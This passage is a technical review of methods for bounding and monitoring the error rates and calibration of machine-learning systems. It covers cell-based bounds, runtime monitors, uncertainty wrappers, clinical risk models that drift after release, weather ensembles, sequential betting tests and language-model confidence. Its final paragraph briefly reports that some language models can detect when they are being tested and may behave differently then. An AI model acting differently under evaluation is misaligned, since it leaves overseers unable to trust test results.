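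Σ oᵢeᵢ.

The method takes a trained classifier and a dataset that represents the operational profile, and has four steps.

1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that all inputs in a cell should share one correct answer.
2. Estimate oᵢ for each cell by smoothing the distribution of the dataset.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the classifier gives the wrong answer. If the cell contains a labelled example, its label is the correct answer. If the cell is empty, the classifier's own most common answer there serves as the correct one.
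4. Add up the products and calculate an upper confidence bound from the uncertainty in each estimate.

The researchers tried this on three artificial datasets of points in a square, with 62,500 or 250,000 cells.

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Average over cells, equally weighted | Average weighted by the profile | Published upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
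| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the main example, the profile raises the estimate because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common.

The gap between the test error and the upper bound is worrying. When test cases follow the profile, their error rate directly estimates the quantity that the method is supposed to bound. If these test sets followed the profile, the bound for the sparse dataset was too low by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the classifiers are robust to small changes in the input, but the third step seems a more likely cause. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer becomes the label and the cell counts as free of errors. The gap is largest where training data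 are sparse, which is consistent with this explanation. Dong and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that the classifier does better than chance in every cell.

The published bounds look too narrow for another reason. They equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the number the paper lists as the estimate's variance, whereas the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. If the listed numbers are variances, the bound for the main example should be about 0.88%.

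Images have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the profile from these compressed images, and test a random sample of cells. They applied this method to a simulated underwater robot recognising six objects in a tank and a real ground robot recognising five traffic signs. For the ground robot, training on deliberately altered images reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They conclude that training for robustness can make a component less reliable overall if it reduces accuracy on normal images too much.

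The method makes seven explicit assumptions. Besides those about cells and labels, it assumes that the dataset represents the operational profile, but developers often deliberately collect equal numbers of each class. It also assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues concede is hard to justify. The version for images also ignores any error in the estimated profile. They doubt that a method with weaker assumptions could be as rigorous, but an engineer who can label a few thousand random inputs from actual use can apply the rare-error calculation directly, which assumes only that those inputs are independent, representative and correctly labelled. The cell method is mainly attractive when labelling that many inputs is too expensive.

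### Guarantees from a monitor

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that no existing method provides the guarantee that a safety-critical system needs. Formal verification can prove that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer, but methods that compute approximate bounds only handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use have millions. Tests that try to activate as many neurons as possible can find faults, but activating more neurons does not reliably reveal more faults.

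One proposed framework has two steps. Engineers first analyse and simulate the whole system to find out which component errors matter. They then analyse the component in detail and connect the two analyses through a common form of guarantee, that the error rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. If the component's errors coincide with failures elsewhere, as in the example of the temporary stop sign, an average error rate is not enough and the guarantee has to apply to the particular input.

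Bensalem and colleagues think a network alone is unlikely to meet such a requirement, so they add a monitor. It records the network's internal features for known inputs, groups similar ones, and encloses each group in a box. A box is positive if the network behaved well on the inputs inside it and negative if it behaved badly. In use, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the input's features fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one. One guarantee bounds the error rate within each box, and another bounds how often future inputs will fall into boxes where the monitor can decide.

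The researchers leave combining these two guarantees to future work and report no test of it. A simple combination is possible but needs a lot of data. With 100 positive boxes, a joint confidence of 95% requires 99.95% confidence in each. Showing that the error rate in each box is at most 0.1% then takes about 7,600 error-free cases per box, or 760,000 in total if the inputs are evenly spread. An engineer who needs to bound only the average error rate over all accepted inputs can pool the boxes and use about 3,000 error-free cases.

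The number of cases required also depends on the formula. Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, as one way to obtain the guarantee for a box. Even at 95% confidence and with no errors, it would require about 1.5 million cases per box instead of 3,000, because it doesn't account for how rare the errors are. With either formula, the engineer has to count errors on fresh inputs, because a box drawn around inputs that the network got right will contain few errors among those same inputs.

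### Uncertainty wrappers

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany developed a method that leaves the model unchanged and estimates its uncertainty from outside. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning Models* (Kläs, 2018) gives two reasons for this. Estimates based on the development data can be overconfident on new data, and the information that predicts an error may differ from the information the model needs for its answer. For example, rain on the lens helps predict whether the model will recognise a traffic sign, even though it doesn't help identify the sign.

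*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build an uncertainty wrapper.

1. List factors that could affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness or motion blur, and factors that show whether the system is within its intended scope, such as its GPS position.
2. Train a decision tree that sorts situations by the quality factors into groups with similar error rates.
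3. On separate data that represent the intended use, count the model's errors in each group and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
4. In use, look up the group for the current situation, combine its bound with the estimated probability of being out of scope, and report the result with the model's answer.

The estimates are underconfident by design, which is usually acceptable in a risk calculation. For example, if a group has 5 errors in 1,000 calibration cases, the observed error rate is 0.5%, but the reported upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 1.6%. A domain expert can also read the tree and check whether its groups make sense.

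Groß and colleagues tested the method on recordings of German traffic signs, with ten successive images per sign as the car approaches. The recognition model was wrong on 7.89% of single images. Taking the most common answer so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The uncertainty of the combined answer is harder to calculate because errors tend to occur together. Dirt on the lens, for example, affects all ten images. Multiplying ten error rates of 7.89% gives about one in 100 billion, but this calculation is valid only if the errors are independent.

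The extended wrapper gives the decision tree information about the series of images, such as how many of them led to the same answer. The table compares the squared loss of the uncertainty estimates and the part of that loss that comes from understating the error rate.

| Answer and uncertainty estimate | Squared loss | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
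| Combined answer, product of the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Combined answer, lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Combined answer, highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Combined answer, extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

For 65.9% of cases, the extended wrapper reported its lowest value, an error rate of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence.

This is the most concrete result from any of the four approaches, but the confidence level is probably too high. The calibration data came from only 392 recorded series. The researchers made 28 versions of each, with different simulated weather and other defects, and used ten images per version, for a total of about 110,000. Images of the same sign are not independent, even if the simulated rain differs. If the model always got either all or none of a sign's images right, the data would amount to 392 independent cases, which even with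 no errors would support only a 1.7% upper bound on the error rate at 99.9% confidence. The effective number of independent cases is somewhere between 392 and 110,000, because the simulated defects do cause many of the errors.

The confidence level also applies to each group's bound separately. The tree had up to eight levels, so it could have up to 256 groups. With 256 groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be about a quarter. The trial also left out the scope check, because all the images were within scope by construction. If the car were out of scope 0.05% of the time, the worst-case assumption of Kläs and colleagues would raise the bound from 0.72% to 0.77%.

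Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the uncertainty wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing cells, in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses a weakness of decision trees, whose estimates can jump when a factor crosses a boundary between groups.

### What standards and regulators have asked for

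Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and found that no released standard specifically covered certifying machine learning. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, did not account for machine learning. A newer standard, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, which is how a trained model typically fails. But it gave no strict criteria for uncertainty or for inputs unlike the training data.

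More specific documents were being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published a first concept paper with guidance for simple machine-learning applications. In 2022, Kläs and colleagues listed ISO/PAS 8800, then a proposal for road vehicles, among the standards that address assurance cases for trained components. Sicking and colleagues noted that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law called for technical documentation of how critical systems work, and they expected evidence about uncertainty estimates to help meet such demands.

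By 2023, Bensalem and colleagues still found that standards and guidelines offered only high-level principles and left the concrete methods to interpretation. At that time, an engineer could not show that an uncertainty estimate was good enough by citing a number in a standard, and had to justify the number in the assurance case. These accounts are at least three years old and do not establish what later versions of ISO/PAS 8800 or EASA's guidance require, so a developer who needs approval today has to work from the current texts.

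### What a passed assessment covers

An assessment applies to the version of the model that the engineers tested. Kaindl and Kramer describe a procedure, from an appendix to the safety standard IEC 61508, for estimating the failure probability of ordinary software from its earlier use. The procedure requires that the software has not changed at all. Retraining changes a model in ways that are hard to trace, so the same rule seems sensible for machine-learning components. Even if a new version gives the same answer as the old one on 99.9% of inputs, errors on the remaining 0.1% could raise the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

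The result also depends on the operational profile. Suppose a detector is wrong on 0.05% of images in dry weather and 1% in heavy rain. If it rains heavily 5% of the time, the overall error rate is just under 0.1% and the detector meets the requirement. In a region where it rains heavily 20% of the time, the same detector has an error rate of 0.24%, even though it performs no worse in rain. A wrapper that recognises rain would still report suitable bounds in both regions, provided that rain causes the same kinds of error in each. This is an advantage over a single average, but it is limited to the factors included in the wrapper, which would not cover a change such as a new sticker design on stop signs.

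The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the chance that a particular component is safe. At 95% confidence, one in 20 components whose error rate is exactly at the limit will pass. If a developer tests ten such versions on separate data, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted. An assessor therefore needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

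All four approaches also assume that someone can describe the intended use well enough to sample from it. This is feasible for traffic signs on German roads but much harder for a general-purpose language model, whose users can ask about anything. Bensalem and colleagues expect such models to be harder to analyze. A developer could still assess one narrow application, such as extracting dates from invoices, but passing that assessment would not support any claim about the same model's confidence in a medical answer.

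## Evidence from systems in use

After release, a model receives cases that nobody selected for a test, and the setting it is used in may change. Hospitals have some of the best records for checking a model's probabilities in use, because they store both the predicted risk and the patient's outcome. In most of the studies below, a model's ranking of patients held up better than its probabilities.

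### Clinical risk models

In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC, the probability that it scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and its calibration was poor.

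Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUC was now between 0.82 and 0.92. The table shows the score threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100, at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

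| Health system | Score needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |

If the score were a reliable percentage at every moment, at least 35% of the patients flagged at MetroHealth should have developed sepsis, but the last column shows that only 20% did. This is more informative about calibration than the different thresholds, which could differ because the hospitals treat different patients. Epic may not intend the score as a percentage, though, and the researchers' calibration plots for each site are a more direct check. Still, a hospital that copied another's threshold, or read the score as a probability, could make serious errors.

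The largest study concerns a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared 27.8 million forecasts for 7.2 million veterans with the outcomes.

| Forecasts made in December | Average predicted risk | Observed frequency |
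|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

In the last two years, the model overestimated the average risk by about a quarter. The AUC stayed stable, and the 10% of patients with the highest scores accounted for about 48% of all events in both the first year and the last. The predicted probabilities were wrong for the patients at highest risk.

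The researchers recalculated the scores from the model's formula. The VA had fitted the model to 2016 data and began using it in January 2019, so only the last two rows date from when it was in use. The researchers link the drift to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the 90-day windows for forecasts made in December 2019 closed in March 2020, so the pandemic can have affected only the last weeks of those windows. Something else probably contributed.

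*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while the models stayed unchanged. Its main measure is the calibration slope, the factor by which a model's logits should be multiplied to best fit the outcomes. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme.

| System | Slope before release | Slope, months 0–5 | Slope, month 6 onwards | AUC before release | AUC, month 6 onwards |
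|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Outcome after a scan | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

If a slope of 0.69 is the only error, events forecast at 80% happen 72% of the time and events forecast at 20% happen 28% of the time. Some of the early fall may be due to validation data that differed from real use from the first day, rather than to drift. Such a difference explains the further fall after month 6 less well.

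The calibration slope was lower when more inputs were missing or arrived late, while changes in patient demographics were almost unrelated to it. This is a correlation in only four systems, but it suggests that missing or late inputs lower the slope, and a check of patient demographics would not detect them. For example, a laboratory result that used to be ready when the model ran may now arrive an hour later.

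Models tested on records but not put into use show similar errors. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a model of severe tooth loss built on 2016 survey data had an AUC of 0.864 that year and 0.850 in 2024, but actual cases per 100 predicted fell from 101 to 79. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports 61 events per 100 predicted in new thyroid cancer patients, despite an AUC near 0.90.

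Calibration can also vary by location. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that a version of its model fitted without London data understated the odds in London by a factor of about 1.6. The version fitted without North East data was right on average for that region, though with a wide margin of error. Small samples can exaggerate such differences. When *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* compared hospitals, most of the variation in average risk came from one hospital with few patients.

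### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters get nearly ideal feedback. Stations record the outcome of a one-day forecast a day later, whether or not anyone acted on the forecast, and forecasting doesn't change the weather. A centre that checks one forecast a day at 1,000 stations collects 365,000 outcomes a year, although outcomes at neighbouring stations are not independent.

All major weather forecasting centres run ensembles, which are sets of simulations with slightly different starting points or physics. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) describes the usual calibration check, the rank histogram, which counts how often the observed value falls in each position among the simulated values. With 50 simulations there are 51 possible positions, all equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated. The observation should therefore fall outside the simulated range in 2 of 51 cases,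 or about 4%. If it does so in 20% of cases, the ensemble is overconfident.

*Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law* (2025) reports that ensembles often lack calibration even with this feedback. Feedback lets forecasters find and correct such errors quickly, but they have to check each new model separately. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) compared forecasts of whether a season would be warmer than the coldest third of seasons. One version of GenCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, was overconfident. SEAS5, an established European system, did better, and a version of GenCast with realistic ocean conditions did best. This was a research experiment rather than a centre's record of its own forecasts, but it shows how much calibration can depend on the data a model receives.

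### Late and selective outcomes

Clinical outcomes arrive more slowly. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the delay ranged from a day to eight weeks. For the VA model it is 90 days, so if the model went wrong on 1 January, the outcomes of that month's forecasts would not be complete until about 1 May. This wait is a bigger obstacle than the sample size, because the VA has more than five million patients and a few thousand would be enough to notice an error as large as the one in the table.

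Some outcomes are never recorded. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition of sepsis that requires a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated counts as not having it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis and 30 of them have it, but doctors test and treat only 20 of those 30. The recorded frequency is 20%, so the correct forecast looks ten percentage points too high. Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

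An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that lead to sepsis being recorded. This makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four systems had already used alerts from the old version, and those alerts could have had the same effect.

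### A warning that prevents what it predicts

A useful warning leads people to act, and their actions change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for what would happen without its warnings. It estimates an 80% risk for 1,000 patients and a 5% risk for another 9,000, and it sends an alert for each patient in the first group. Doctors treat 75% of the patients with alerts, and the treatment prevents half of the events.

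| Forecast | Patients | Events without alerts | Events with alerts | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 50% |
| 5% | 9,000 | 450 | 450 | 5% |

The model now looks overconfident by 30 points because its alerts prevented 300 events. Recalibrating it on these records would lower the 80% forecasts to 50%. If the hospital sends alerts only for forecasts above 60%, the alerts for these patients would stop, the 300 events would return, and the new forecasts would look far too low.

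Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. In one set of simulations, when the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts followed by the event appeared about 65% below its true value, although the model had not changed.

Their remedy is to estimate the prevented events and add them back. In the example, treatment lowers a patient's risk by 40 points, the alerts lead to treatment for 7.5% of all patients, and 10% of all patients have an alert. The corrected frequency is

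50% + (40% × 7.5%) / 10% = 80%.

This correction needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed that the treatment lowered the risk by only 30 points, the corrected frequency would be 72.5% and the calibrated model would still look overconfident. Estimating the effect from hospital records requires the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome. The method also assumes that the model affects treatment only through alerts. If that holds, the model doesn't affect outcomes among patients without an alert, so the hospital can check their forecasts directly.

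Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would avoid most of these assumptions, but if the hospital withheld alerts from 100 of the high-risk patients in the example, about 30 would suffer an event that the alert would have prevented.

Warnings that prevented events probably don't explain why the predicted risks in the VA data were too high. Between the 2018 and 2019 forecasts, events fell by 15% among the tenth of patients with the highest scores and by 24% among the rest. If acting on high scores had caused the fall, events should have fallen more among the high-scoring patients.

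### Sequential tests

If nothing changes and the weeks are independent, a hospital that tests calibration every week at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any test designed for one fixed sample will eventually give a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it. Sequential tests avoid this, even when the user checks them after every case.

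One way to test whether a model's forecasts are still calibrated is to bet against them with imaginary money. Suppose someone suspects that events forecast at 80% now happen only 70% of the time. The stake starts at 1. Each time the event happens, they multiply the stake by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and each time it doesn't, by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the forecasts are right, the stake is a martingale whose average stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. They can therefore check the stake as often as they like and treat reaching 20 as grounds for an alarm.

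If the true frequency has fallen to 70%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 110 cases. With bets designed for the size of the change, it takes about 410 cases after a fall to 75% and about 30 after a fall to 60%. These numbers assume that the bet starts when the change does. If the bet has already run for 1,000 cases in which the forecasts were right, the stake has shrunk to almost nothing and needs about 1,000 more cases to reach 20. Dividing the initial stake among bets that start at successive cases, with shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, cuts this to about 600. Any delay in learning the outcomes also delays the test.

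Farran's monitor combines many bets and estimates when the change began. On a standard artificial benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only some kinds of input. This is expected, since the unaffected cases provide no evidence of a change.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests the calibration slope of models that predict loan defaults. The test is designed to ignore changes that multiply every loan's odds of default by the same factor. A lender may want to ignore such changes during a recession, but a monitor of this kind could miss much of the VA model's error, which came largely from a fall in the overall frequency of the outcome it predicted.

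Other tests track the loss instead of calibration. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raises an alarm when the average loss since release is demonstrably higher than before release. It makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs the true outcomes and can react slowly because it averages over all cases since release. For example, if events forecast at 80% start to happen 70% of the time, the squared loss on those forecasts rises from 0.16 to 0.22. After 10,000 cases at the old rate, 2,000 at the new rate raise the average only to 0.17. The loss can also rise because new cases are harder to predict, even if the model is still calibrated.

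Betting can also detect a loss of exchangeability, because new scores are then no longer equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. If 30% of new scores start to fall in the top tenth, a bet designed for this change grows to 20 times its starting value after about 20 cases, if there are many earlier cases to compare them with. But as more changed cases join the comparison, the ranks even out and the evidence stops growing.

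Such an alarm shows that the data have changed, which may or may not affect calibration. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that successive scores can depend on each other even without a shift, for example when a forecaster's errors persist from one day to the next. The test's limit on false alarms is then no longer guaranteed.

### Monitoring without outcomes, and recalibration

When outcomes arrive late, a developer may want to estimate a model's errors without them. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but this is correct only if average confidence still matches accuracy, which is what the developer wants to find out. According to *The Premise Is the Problem*, other researchers train a second model to predict the first one's errors, or reweight past cases to match the new inputs. These methods can respond as soon as the inputs change, but they can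 fail if the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, as can the likelihood-ratio weights for prediction sets.

A few known outcomes can correct such estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is named after this general approach. Suppose a second model estimates an average loss of 0.12 on 10,000 recent cases, and the true loss on 200 of them with known outcomes averages 0.03 higher than the estimate. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is then 0.15. The 200 cases must be a random sample of the 10,000, which they would not be in a hospital that knows outcomes only for treated patients.

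Data problems are easier to observe. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late inputs were visible at the moment of prediction, and they increased before or alongside the loss of calibration. A hospital can easily monitor them, but they don't show how large the calibration error is.

The standard repair is to recalibrate the model on recent cases. For models that predict deaths in intensive care, *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting a logistic correction to 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions and checking it every quarter. This assumes that new patients will resemble those of the past year.

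Detecting such an error also takes many patients. A unit with 2,000 admissions a year and a 10% death rate has about 50 deaths every three months, and chance alone can move the ratio of observed to predicted deaths by about 25% in either direction over that period. An error as large as the VA model's could easily go unnoticed in three months of data. A full year of data would probably reveal it, but by then the model would have been wrong for months.

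### Language models and real requests

Most evidence on the calibration of language models comes from test questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence.

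*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) used records from a Luxembourgish platform to test how well models predict users' next "like". A model with eight billion parameters was right 54% of the time. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, or about 74% overall. The 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy equals its expected calibration error (ECE), so the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. Its squared loss was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always giving 50% confidence. But predicting likes is very different from answering users' questions.

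None of these studies tests whether the confidence a deployed assistant expressed to its users matched how often it answered their real requests correctly. Developers may have data on this, but the published results do not establish how well calibrated assistants are in ordinary use. Calibration in use is hard to measure mainly because nobody routinely records the correct answers. A user who doesn't complain may not have noticed a mistake, and many requests, such as those for advice or a poem, have no single right answer.

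A developer could draw 1,000 random requests with checkable answers, record the model's confidence in its answers and pay experts to judge them. That would measure the overall gap between confidence and accuracy to within about three percentage points. The result would apply only to that version of the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a provider's update can change calibration.

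Researchers have also reported that some language models can detect when they are being tested. If a model expresses confidence differently when it detects a test, its calibration on the test may not match its calibration in use, even if the test consists of realistic requests.
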